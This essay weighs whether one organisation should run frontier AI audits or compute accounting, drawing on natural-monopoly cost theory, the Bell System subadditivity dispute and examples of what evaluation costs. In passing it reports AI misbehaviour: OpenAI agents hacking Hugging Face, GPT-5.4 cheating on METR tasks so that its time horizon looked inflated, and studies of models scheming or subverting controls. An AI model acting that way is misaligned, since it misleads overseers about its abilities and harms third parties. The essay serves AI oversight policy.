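# One Shared Body for AI Audits or Compute Accounting: Natural Monopoly, Joint Costs and Independence

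## Who evaluates AI developers and counts their compute today

A small number of outside organisations examine the companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Some of these examiners are charities, some are companies, and two of the best known are government institutes. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and in 2026 several agreed to work inside a developer's offices. A related job is checking how much computing power ("compute") a developer uses and for what. Hardly anyone outside the developers does this with access to their records. Both jobs cost a lot to set up, and much of what an examiner builds for one developer might serve for the next. This raises the question of whether one organisation should do the work for everyone, as one company usually lays the water pipes for a town.

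### Evaluation, audit and compute accounting

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to inform a judgement about risk. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR used its Time Horizon suite, a set of software tasks that it grades by how long they take a skilled person. The score is roughly the length of task that a model completes half the time. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version with fewer guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR warned that the measurement depended heavily on how it handled the results, so even a ready-made suite required judgement.

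An audit is broader than an evaluation. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, often using evaluations and non-public records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that testing models is not enough because harm can come from a model that the public never sees, or from weak security around it. A model could do well on every evaluation while its developer ran an unreleased successor with almost no monitoring, and only someone examining the company would notice.

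METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes close to an audit in this sense. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then published one report covering all of them. METR assessed companies, and it designed the exercise to be repeated on a schedule whether or not anyone was releasing a model.

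The exercise lacked a settled standard to audit against because none exists, a point Krywko makes about the whole field in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The vocabulary is also loose. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology puts assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying under one heading. It adds that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

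Compute accounting means measuring, recording and checking how much computing power a developer uses and for what. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Someone checking this total would want to confirm the number of chips and days, and find out whether chips elsewhere had contributed to the same model.

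### The examiners and their money

METR is the examiner with the longest public record. It lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen. It worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement, which was possible because DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download those models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of a model.

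Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Philanthropic grants paid for its early work, and it now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which gives it a commercial side that METR lacks. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab with charitable status in the United States, led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It builds open tools for studying how models behave and runs its own investigations.

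Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also formerly called a safety institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Both test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and the UK institute signed one with Microsoft.

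Other organisations besides these five also test models. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers about outside testing, OpenAI named five testers of its o3 model: both government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a firm not among those above. Some of the overlap may have been useful, since different teams find different things, but each team still had to get to know the same model.

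### How outside assessment spread in 2026

OpenAI says it first supported independent evaluations of early, pre-release versions of a model in 2023, with the launch of GPT-4. For the next three years, developers usually gave a few outside teams access to a nearly finished model and published some of the teams' findings in their own documentation.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, though developers may decline to take part, Newsday reported. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further and called for a US-led standards body that would independently test frontier models (PYMNTS, *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

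Several incidents then changed the argument. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to superintelligence. A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development. Its first step was to place independent evaluators permanently inside the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei promised them a right to publish and the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to some internal systems and staff. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions offices, access badges and company laptops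 for the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of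 AI tools, but he gave no names (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

The accord is least detailed on the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real, and OpenAI had to fill it for itself in November.

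On 16 November the company named four embedded assessors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They mostly divide the subject between them:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look at training, at testing and at internal use.
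- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, the tests the company uses to detect things like deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

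NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised in September. Transluce, one of the assessors, also states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its terms are not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

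How the assessors were chosen matters as much to the question of a single provider as how much they can see. OpenAI chose them and agreed the scope of each assessment with them. If Google or Meta now does the same, different teams will negotiate new terms and learn that company's systems from scratch.

### What exists for compute

No organisation is known to play METR's role for compute by going to one developer after another and using a standard method to produce a checked figure. Most compute figures come from the developers themselves, who often publish none for their newest models.

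Laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then notify the European Commission. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The hypothetical training run described earlier, at 3.5 × 10^25 operations, would fall between the two. Under both laws, the developer makes the initial calculation.

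Outsiders can also estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses public information about a model's size, training data and hardware, and estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. Such estimates are good enough for ranking models or following a trend over years, but they are weak evidence of whether a model exceeds a legal limit. If the true figure were a third of the estimate, GPT-4 would fall below the European threshold.

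Proposals for firmer arrangements are still general. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the non-public information that auditors should see, which would make compute accounting one part of an audit. Anthropic has proposed rules that would start with compute thresholds and later replace them with thresholds based on what models can do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's reasoning is that the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. That would make compute less useful for deciding which developers to regulate. Compute accounting would matter more under Amodei's plan to limit the pace of AI progress, because it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a developer had slowed down without knowing how it was using its chips.

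### Joint costs, and what "one body" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a team spends $5 million designing a suite of tests for hacking ability, and running the suite on one model costs $200,000. If the team tests six developers' models, the total is $6.2 million. If six teams each build their own suite and test one model, the total is $31.2 million. The $5 million is a joint cost, which means that someone incurs it once for several customers and no part of it belongs to one of them alone. Any way of dividing it among the developers is therefore a convention, not a measure of how much each one caused.

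Specialists' salaries, by contrast, grow with the number of developers audited, however many organisations share the work, because a specialist who spends a month inside OpenAI cannot spend the same month inside Meta. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team.

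Still, if joint costs are large enough, one provider seems cheaper than several. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can produce what customers want more cheaply than any group of suppliers could. Before applying that idea to AI, it helps to specify who the one supplier would be, because people who want "one body" for AI oversight have at least four different arrangements in mind.

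In one arrangement, a single standard-setter writes the criteria and decides who is fit to examine, while many examiners do the work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and would oversee a growing number of private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit.

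A single fund would collect money from developers, governments or donors and use it to pay examiners, so that no examiner depended on a fee from the company it examined. The fund could also pay for a test suite once and let every examiner use it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, and a common fund is one candidate.

A single assigner decides which examiner goes to which developer. Anthropic's proposed rules would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and The Decoder reports that the company also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient one. There could still be a dozen evaluators, but developers would lose the free choice among them that OpenAI had in November.

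In the last arrangement, a single examiner runs the tests, reads the records and reaches the findings for every developer. This is the strict meaning of "single body", and Hassabis's testing body is the closest to it of the 2026 proposals. The $5 million example seems to support this arrangement, since the saving comes from one team doing work that six would otherwise repeat. The other three arrangements can each exist alongside any number of examiners, so an argument for one of them is not by itself an argument for a single examiner.

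## The cost test for a natural monopoly with several outputs

A market is a natural monopoly only if one provider can do all the work more cheaply than any possible division of it among several providers, so the saving from building one test suite instead of six is not enough by itself. For a firm with one product, this test is easy to apply if you know the firm's costs. It is much harder with two products, and the best-known attempt, on the American telephone system, ended in a dispute that could not be settled with the available data.

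### One product

Suppose every firm has access to the same technology, and let C(q) be the lowest cost of producing a quantity q. Customers want a total quantity Q. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the test as an inequality:

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

The inequality must hold for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. If it does, cost is subadditive at Q, and a market whose customers want Q is a natural monopoly, even if several firms now serve it.

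The simplest case is a fixed cost F plus a constant cost c for each unit, so that C = F + cq. To produce a total output Q, one firm spends F + cQ and k firms spend kF + cQ, so each extra firm adds F to the total cost. Average cost, F/q + c, falls as a firm's output grows, which is the definition of economies of scale for a single product. If average cost falls up to Q, cost must be subadditive there, because every smaller firm would have a higher average cost than a single firm producing Q. Marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, stays at c throughout. Some definitions of natural monopoly require falling marginal cost, but Joskow says they are wrong.

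The converse fails because one firm can still be cheapest after its average cost has started to rise. In Joskow's example, C = 1 + q², average cost is q + 1/q, which falls until q = 1 and rises afterwards. Two firms producing a total of Q minimize their combined cost by splitting output equally, which costs 2 + Q²/2.

| Total output Q | One firm's cost | One firm's average cost | Two equal firms' cost |
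|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.2 | 2.44 | 2.03 | 2.72 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

At outputs between 1 and √2, a single firm is past its most efficient size but still cheaper than two, because a second firm would add another fixed cost of 1, which exceeds the savings from splitting production. Beyond √2 two firms are cheaper, and beyond √6, or about 2.45, three are. The technology is the same at every output, so whether there is a natural monopoly depends on demand. Telephone networks may be a real example. Joskow cites Richard Posner's observation that the cost per subscriber can rise as a network grows while a single network remains cheaper than two.

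C(q) is the cost for an idealised firm that wastes nothing and can hire its equipment period by period. It therefore excludes sunk costs, which matter when a rival is deciding whether to enter.

### Several products

A telephone company sells local calls and long-distance calls. Write x for the quantity of local calls, y for long-distance calls and C(x, y) for the lowest cost of supplying both. The test keeps its form:

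C(x, y) < C(x₁, y₁) + C(x₂, y₂) + … + C(xₖ, yₖ)

The firms' local calls must add up to x and their long-distance calls to y. They can now divide the work in many more ways. Two firms could each specialise in one kind of call, or each carry half of both kinds, or one could take most of the local calls and a few of the long-distance ones. The single firm has to be cheaper than every one of these arrangements.

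Average cost is no help here, because there is no natural way to add a local call to a long-distance one. Cesaroni, Kerstens and Van de Woestyne (2020) trace the usual way round this to work by the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig between 1977 and 1982. You fix the mix of outputs, treat one bundle in that mix as the unit and see what happens to the cost per bundle as the number of bundles grows. Plotted on a graph with x on one axis and y on the other, the bundles in a fixed mix lie on a straight line from the origin, called a ray, so the cost per bundle is the "ray average cost". There are economies of scale along the ray if multiplying all outputs by some λ greater than 1 multiplies cost by less than λ:

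C(λx, λy) < λC(x, y)

Economies of scope concern the mix itself. They exist if one firm can make both products for less than two specialists:

C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y)

Shared equipment is the usual reason. Fuss and Waverman (1981), in *Regulation and the Multiproduct Firm*, give the example of local exchange switches, which handle both local and long-distance calls. Regulators traditionally called shared costs "joint" only when the outputs come in fixed proportions, such as the daytime and night-time capacity of one circuit, and called other shared costs "common". Fuss and Waverman treat the two as one problem because both come from using the same inputs to produce several outputs.

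The incremental cost of x is what a firm already making y would spend to add x:

IC(x | y) = C(x, y) − C(0, y)

Dividing this by x gives the average incremental cost. If it falls as x grows while y stays fixed, there are economies of scale in x alone.

Cost complementarity means that making more of one product lowers the marginal cost of the other. For a smooth cost function, the condition is:

∂²C/∂x∂y < 0

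Fuss and Waverman warn against relying on marginal costs alone. If the cost of producing outputs x and y is C = x^0.6 × y^0.6, the marginal cost of each output falls as that output rises, so each product considered separately seems to have economies of scale. But doubling both outputs multiplies cost by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, which is a diseconomy of scale.

### Why scale economies are not enough

William Sharkey, who wrote the standard book on the theory of natural monopoly, gives a cost function that Joskow also uses:

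C = x + y + (xy)^(1/3)

The cost function has economies of scale everywhere. One unit of each product costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and eight units of each cost 8 + 8 + 4 = 20, so the average cost of a bundle containing one unit of each falls from 3 to 2.5. A firm with these costs would see its average cost fall as it grew, and might reasonably think it was a natural monopoly.

Two specialists would still undercut a firm that makes both products. A firm making one unit of x and no y spends 1, and so does a firm making one unit of y and no x, for a total of 2, while the joint firm spends 3. At eight units of each, the specialists spend 16 and the joint firm spends 20. The last term in the formula is the added cost of making both products in one firm, as if the two production lines interfered with each other. This cost grows more slowly than output, which creates the economies of scale, but specialists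 never pay it.

Economies of scope are necessary for subadditivity because a single firm must produce the outputs at a lower total cost than any group of firms could, including a pair of specialists. With two or more products, economies of scale are neither necessary nor sufficient, as Sharkey (2018) points out. He gives the cost function C = 1 + (x + y)² + (xy)^(1/2), whose economies of scale run out at x + y = 1. At x = 1 and y = 0.1, output is just past that point, but one firm spends about 2.53, compared with 2.92 for two firms that each make half of both outputs and 3.01 for two specialists.

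Economies of scale and scope together do not guarantee a natural monopoly, because half-size copies and specialists are only two of the ways to divide the work. Suppose a market needs one unit of each of two products. One firm can make both for 3.8, while two specialists would spend 4 in total. Ray average cost also falls as output grows in any fixed mix, so the single firm costs less than two half-size copies. But if two firms each make 0.75 of one product and 0.25 of the other, with opposite mixes, and each spends 1.6, they can supply the whole market for 3.2, less than the single firm's 3.8.

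### Conditions that are sufficient

Baumol, in 1977 and again in his 1982 book with Panzar and Willig, *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*, looked for conditions that rule out every way of dividing output among several firms without testing each one. Joskow lists three sets of conditions, each sufficient on its own.

One sufficient condition for a natural monopoly is economies of scope together with falling average incremental cost for every product. If two firms both make product x, falling average incremental cost makes it cheaper to move all of x to the firm with the lower average incremental cost. The same goes for product y. Once no two firms make the same product, economies of scope make it cheaper to merge the firms that remain.

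A shared fixed cost easily produces this pattern. Suppose there are two products, and any firm must spend 5 to open, 1 to set up each product line and 2 for each unit. One firm making a unit of each product spends 11. Two specialists spend 16 in total, and two firms that each make half a unit of both products spend 18. The average incremental cost of making x units of either product is 2 + 1/x, which keeps falling as x grows, so this is a natural monopoly at any size.

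Another set of conditions uses trans-ray convexity. On the graph of x against y, a line that slopes downwards across the rays, say from two units of x alone to two units of y alone, has a different mix at every point. Trans-ray convexity means that a mixed bundle on this line costs no more than the weighted average of the bundles on either side of it. In Joskow's summary, the economies of making products together must outweigh any diseconomies in making one of them. Sharkey's function with the cube root fails this badly, because two units of either product alone cost 2, while the bundle halfway between, one of each, costs 3. The lopsided example also fails, because cost is higher at the middle of the line than just to either side.

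Joskow pairs trans-ray convexity with falling average incremental cost. Pairing it with falling ray average cost also works, and the proof has two steps. First, for any division of the market's bundle among several firms, we scale up each firm's output, keeping its mix fixed, until it reaches a line through that bundle. Ray average cost falls as output grows, so each firm now has a lower cost per unit. Second, the market's bundle is a weighted average of the scaled-up bundles. Because cost is convex along the line, one firm can produce the market's bundle for no more than the weighted average of their costs, which is less than the total cost of the original division. Cost has to be convex along only one such line through the bundle that customers want.

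The last set of conditions is a strong form of cost complementarity, in which making more of any product does not raise the marginal cost of any product, including its own. Complementarity between different products alone does not guarantee that one firm can produce everything at the lowest cost. With C = x² + y² − 0.1xy, making more x lowers the marginal cost of y, but one firm making a unit of each spends 1.9, while two firms each making half a unit of both spend 0.95 in total.

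### The Bell System tests

All of this assumes that someone knows the cost function. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the US Justice Department was trying to break up AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone network. AT&T defended itself partly by claiming to be a natural monopoly. Evans and Heckman, two economists who served as rebuttal witnesses for the government, tested this claim in *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (1984). They used annual data on the whole Bell System from 1947 to 1977, which gave them 31 observations. For each year they had total cost, the quantities of local and long-distance service, the prices of capital, labour and materials, and an index of technology.

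Evans and Heckman fitted a "translog" cost function, which makes the logarithm of cost a quadratic function of the logarithms of the other variables. This function can take many shapes, but it has 32 coefficients, one more than the number of observations. Restrictions from economic theory, such as the rule that doubling all input prices doubles cost, reduced the number to 21. *More on Breaking Up Bell* (Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi, 1988) quotes Evans and Heckman as saying that the data "resoundingly" rejected these restrictions. Evans and Heckman imposed them anyway, as other researchers did.

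They used the fitted function to compare the cost of producing Bell's actual output in each year from 1958 to 1977 in a single firm with the cost of splitting it between two hypothetical firms in many different proportions. For 1961, every split they tried was cheaper than the single firm, by between 8% and 25%. The best split saved 13% in 1958 and 59% in 1976. On these figures, Bell was not a natural monopoly. But the estimates were rough, with a standard error of 15 percentage points for 1958 and 20 for 1976, and it is hard to believe that splitting a telephone company in two would more than halve its costs.

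Charnes and colleagues used the same data and the same translog form and got the opposite answer in all 20 years. They estimated that even the least harmful division would have raised costs by 11% in 1958 and by 86% in 1974. They fitted the curve differently. An ordinary regression runs a curve through the middle of the data, but theirs ran along the bottom, so that no year's cost fell below it. A good argument for this is that C is supposed to be the lowest possible cost, and a real company may waste money. They also showed that Evans and Heckman's curve underestimated Bell's costs in every year from 1947 to 1958 and overestimated them in every year from 1969 to 1977, by as much as 16%.

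Evans and Heckman replied in the same issue of *Management Science*, in a rejoinder that Charnes and colleagues reprint. They argued that the assumptions that went with the fitting method mattered, while the method itself hardly did. Their critics had added restrictions on how firms respond to input prices, had used what Evans and Heckman said were wrong figures for each input's share of cost, and had not corrected for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's error to carry over into the next. An earlier model by the same critics, with the right cost shares, had coefficients that correlated at 0.98 with Evans and Heckman's. In that model too, splitting Bell was cheaper from 1962 onwards.

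A comparison in the rejoinder also weakens everyone's case. Evans and Heckman fitted the translog function to the cost data alone, without the cost shares and without correcting for serial correlation. For 1961, the best way to divide Bell came out 105% more expensive than the single firm, with a standard error of 72 points. When they added only the correction, the best division became 52% cheaper, with a standard error of 21 points. They took this as support for their original finding, because they considered the correction necessary. But if one technical choice can change the estimate this much, the data contribute very little to the answer. Evans and Heckman themselves called the Bell data "fragile" and wrote that they were uninformative without added assumptions.

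They also pointed out that in any such test, one cheaper division is enough to show that a firm is not a natural monopoly, but failing to find one shows only that the divisions tried were not cheaper. To prove that AT&T was a natural monopoly, its experts would have needed the cost of every possible combination of outputs. The burden of proof was on AT&T, so the government only had to show that the evidence fell short.

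Later studies disagreed. Beresteanu's *Nonparametric analysis of cost complementarities in the telecommunications industry* describes how Röller in 1990 applied a different cost function to the same Bell data and concluded that Bell had been a natural monopoly after all. Shin and Ying in 1992 used data on 58 local telephone companies from before the breakup and found no subadditivity. Wilson and Zhou in 2001 studied 66 local companies from 1988 to 1995 and did find subadditivity.

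### Costs that nobody has observed

Better statistics would not have solved the underlying problem. To know whether two firms could have done Bell's work more cheaply in 1970, you need the cost of running a half-size Bell with 1970 technology, but no such company existed. The closest match in the data was Bell itself in an earlier year, when it was smaller but also had older equipment. Output and technology rose together so smoothly over the 31 years that any estimate has to rely on assumptions to separate the effects of size and technology.

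Fuss and Waverman saw part of the problem in 1981, when they wrote that a test for subadditivity requires knowing costs close to zero output. The translog function cannot represent a specialist firm, which produces none of at least one output, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Ivaldi and McCullough (2001), in *Subadditivity Tests for Network Separation Using a Generalized McFadden Cost Function*, see this as a general limit of the Bell studies. A proper test needs a formula that allows zero outputs and behaves sensibly when extended beyond the data, and they say that neither the translog nor the quadratic form used to challenge it does both.

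Beresteanu worked out what data would be enough to test costs if the researcher assumed no particular formula for them. Economies of scope can be checked only where there are specialists to compare with the combined firm. Subadditivity can be checked only for a firm that produces at least twice the smallest observed quantity of each product. Suppose the smallest company on record handles 60 million local calls a year and the largest 110 million. However you divide the largest company's calls between two firms, one of them gets 55 million or fewer, and the data include no company that small. The data therefore cannot show subadditivity anywhere in that industry. Any verdict comes from the formula the researcher picked, which would explain why different formulas gave different verdicts on Bell.

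He instead tested for cost complementarity between two products, which is easier because it can be checked by comparing companies of similar size, without any specialists or very small firms. Using the data on local companies from 1988 to 1995, he could not reject the hypothesis that local and long-distance calls were complementary, and he found a larger effect in small companies. This is useful evidence for producing the two services together, but as the example with squares showed, complementarity between products does not establish that one firm should supply the whole market.

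A newer test avoids the need to choose a formula. In *Addition and aggregative efficiency*, Färe and Karagiannis (2023) compare the efficiency of a group of firms with that of an imaginary firm that has their average inputs and outputs. The calculation is simple, but it assumes that half the inputs can always make at least half the output, which is false of anything with a large fixed cost. The test can detect gains from combining different products, but not the saving from paying a large fixed cost only once, so it would be of little use for deciding whether AI examiners should share a test suite.

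Ivaldi and McCullough took a more practical approach to American freight railroads, using data from 1978 to 1997. They ran the test under several assumptions about how much of a railroad's fixed cost a second company would have to duplicate, rather than trying to establish the amount. They applied it to parts of the business as well as the whole. One test compared the cost of a single company that owned both tracks and trains with the total cost of two companies that each ran one of them. The single company was cheaper in only 5% of 217 cases if separation duplicated none of the fixed costs, in 65% if it raised fixed costs by a third, and in 91% if it doubled them.

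They also estimated costs for an average railroad, assuming that separation duplicated no fixed costs. Putting the tracks in a separate company raised total cost by about 2.4% compared with the fully combined railroad. Also dividing the trains among three companies, each carrying one type of freight, brought the increase to about 36%. Even without duplicated fixed costs, then, breaking up the train business would have been much more expensive than separating the tracks.

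## Which evaluation costs can be shared between developers

The railroad results depended on how much of the fixed cost a second company would have to duplicate. The same is true of AI examiners, whose costs are easier to separate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into developing methods, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. An examiner can develop a method once and use it on any number of developers, but it has to collect and judge evidence again for each developer, and often for each new model.

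### What an examiner pays for once

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the security firm SpecterOps, took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, its hardest range so far (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Running a model on it costs far less. In November 2026 AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the range 12 times with the model's cyber safeguards off, and it broke in every time. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, so all 12 cost around $2,000. If five specialists on $200,000 a year had built the range, their pay for the five months would have been over $400,000, about 200 times the cost of the 12 attempts.

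A cyber range that simulates a company network contains nothing specific to OpenAI, so it is a joint cost. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other developers' models. The institute is used to working across developers, having studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Human baselines are another large cost. A baseline is a record of how long people take to complete a task, and METR's Time Horizon scores depend on them. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new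 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and "easily" cost more than a million dollars.

That implies over $300 an hour, six times METR's minimum. The estimate assumes specialists, who presumably charge far more than the minimum, so the $160,000 based on METR's lowest rate is best treated as a minimum. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the tasks. Even high pay may not attract enough people. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would spend several weeks on one task, since they might have to quit their jobs. Two examiners that each insisted on their own baselines would have to recruit from the same small group.

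Some tests cost less. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave $70,000 in March 2025 for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. But these tests consist of questions with short answers, while a test of whether a model can carry out weeks of work needs a realistic setting and people who have done such work.

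Examiners also need software to run tests, and they already share much of it without merging. AISI used British public money to write Inspect, a framework anyone can use. METR, an American charity, dropped its own framework, Vivaria, and moved to Inspect. It then built Hawk, which runs Inspect tasks on Amazon's cloud service and handles isolation, passwords and logs, as AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* describes. METR released Hawk openly too, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that at least one government unit uses it. METR and Epoch AI also shared the work of building MirrorCode, a test in which models must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

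Secure facilities are harder to classify. An examiner needs isolated computers for unreleased models and a safe place to keep confidential records. One such site could in principle serve every developer, but a developer may prefer to keep its secrets on its own premises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the workspace and equipment when six METR employees started work there in October 2026. Under that arrangement each developer has its own secure site, so little of the facility cost can be shared.

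### What returns with each developer and model

Every model needs its own test runs, and their cost varies widely. The figures below for AISI's runs of 100 million tokens come from The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The costs for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which makes the test.

| Model | Test | Cost of model usage |
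|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI cyber range, 100 million tokens | $1.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI cyber range, 100 million tokens | about $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | AISI cyber range, 100 million tokens | about $85 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, median successful run | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy, median successful run | $429 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, depending on settings | about $17,000 to $50,000 |

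Human testing was the cheap part of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Even $50,000 spent on runs is a fraction of one researcher's salary, and developers often give examiners free tokens, so runs are unlikely to be the main recurring cost.

Finding out what a model can do at its best probably costs more. A model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant parts. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget,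 so an examiner that stops too early will understate how dangerous a model is.

Spending more on a run does not reliably produce a higher score. In one series of ARC-AGI-3 runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, but the low-effort run cost more, at about $38,000 against $26,000. Someone has to try several set-ups to find a good one. OpenAI says an examiner would ideally build a harness for every combination of task and model, but calls this impractical. METR instead uses a few standard harnesses for all the models it compares. This saves money and makes scores comparable, but it risks missing an ability that a model shows only in a harness designed for it.

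Someone also has to check the results. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers excluded successes in which the model had cheated. OpenAI wants examiners to review samples for such problems every time they run an assessment. A reviewer can reuse a checklist of known tricks, but the next model may cheat in ways the checklist doesn't cover.

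Evaluators may have to repeat their work when a developer updates a model without renaming it. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version and got stronger results, including the first completion of both ranges it had at the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want automatic monitoring between deeper assessments, which would add a recurring cost.

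Access is also specific to each developer. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, so lawyers on both sides negotiate each one from scratch. They recommend standard terms, which would turn some of this legal work into a shared cost, but reading each developer's records would take just as long. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and knowing how Anthropic monitors its agents is little help in judging Meta's monitoring.

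Even repeating a developer's own tests can take a lot of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says that an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. It also says that thorough replication takes substantial time and computing power, and that few organisations are qualified to do rigorous third-party assessments.

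### Budgets and staff

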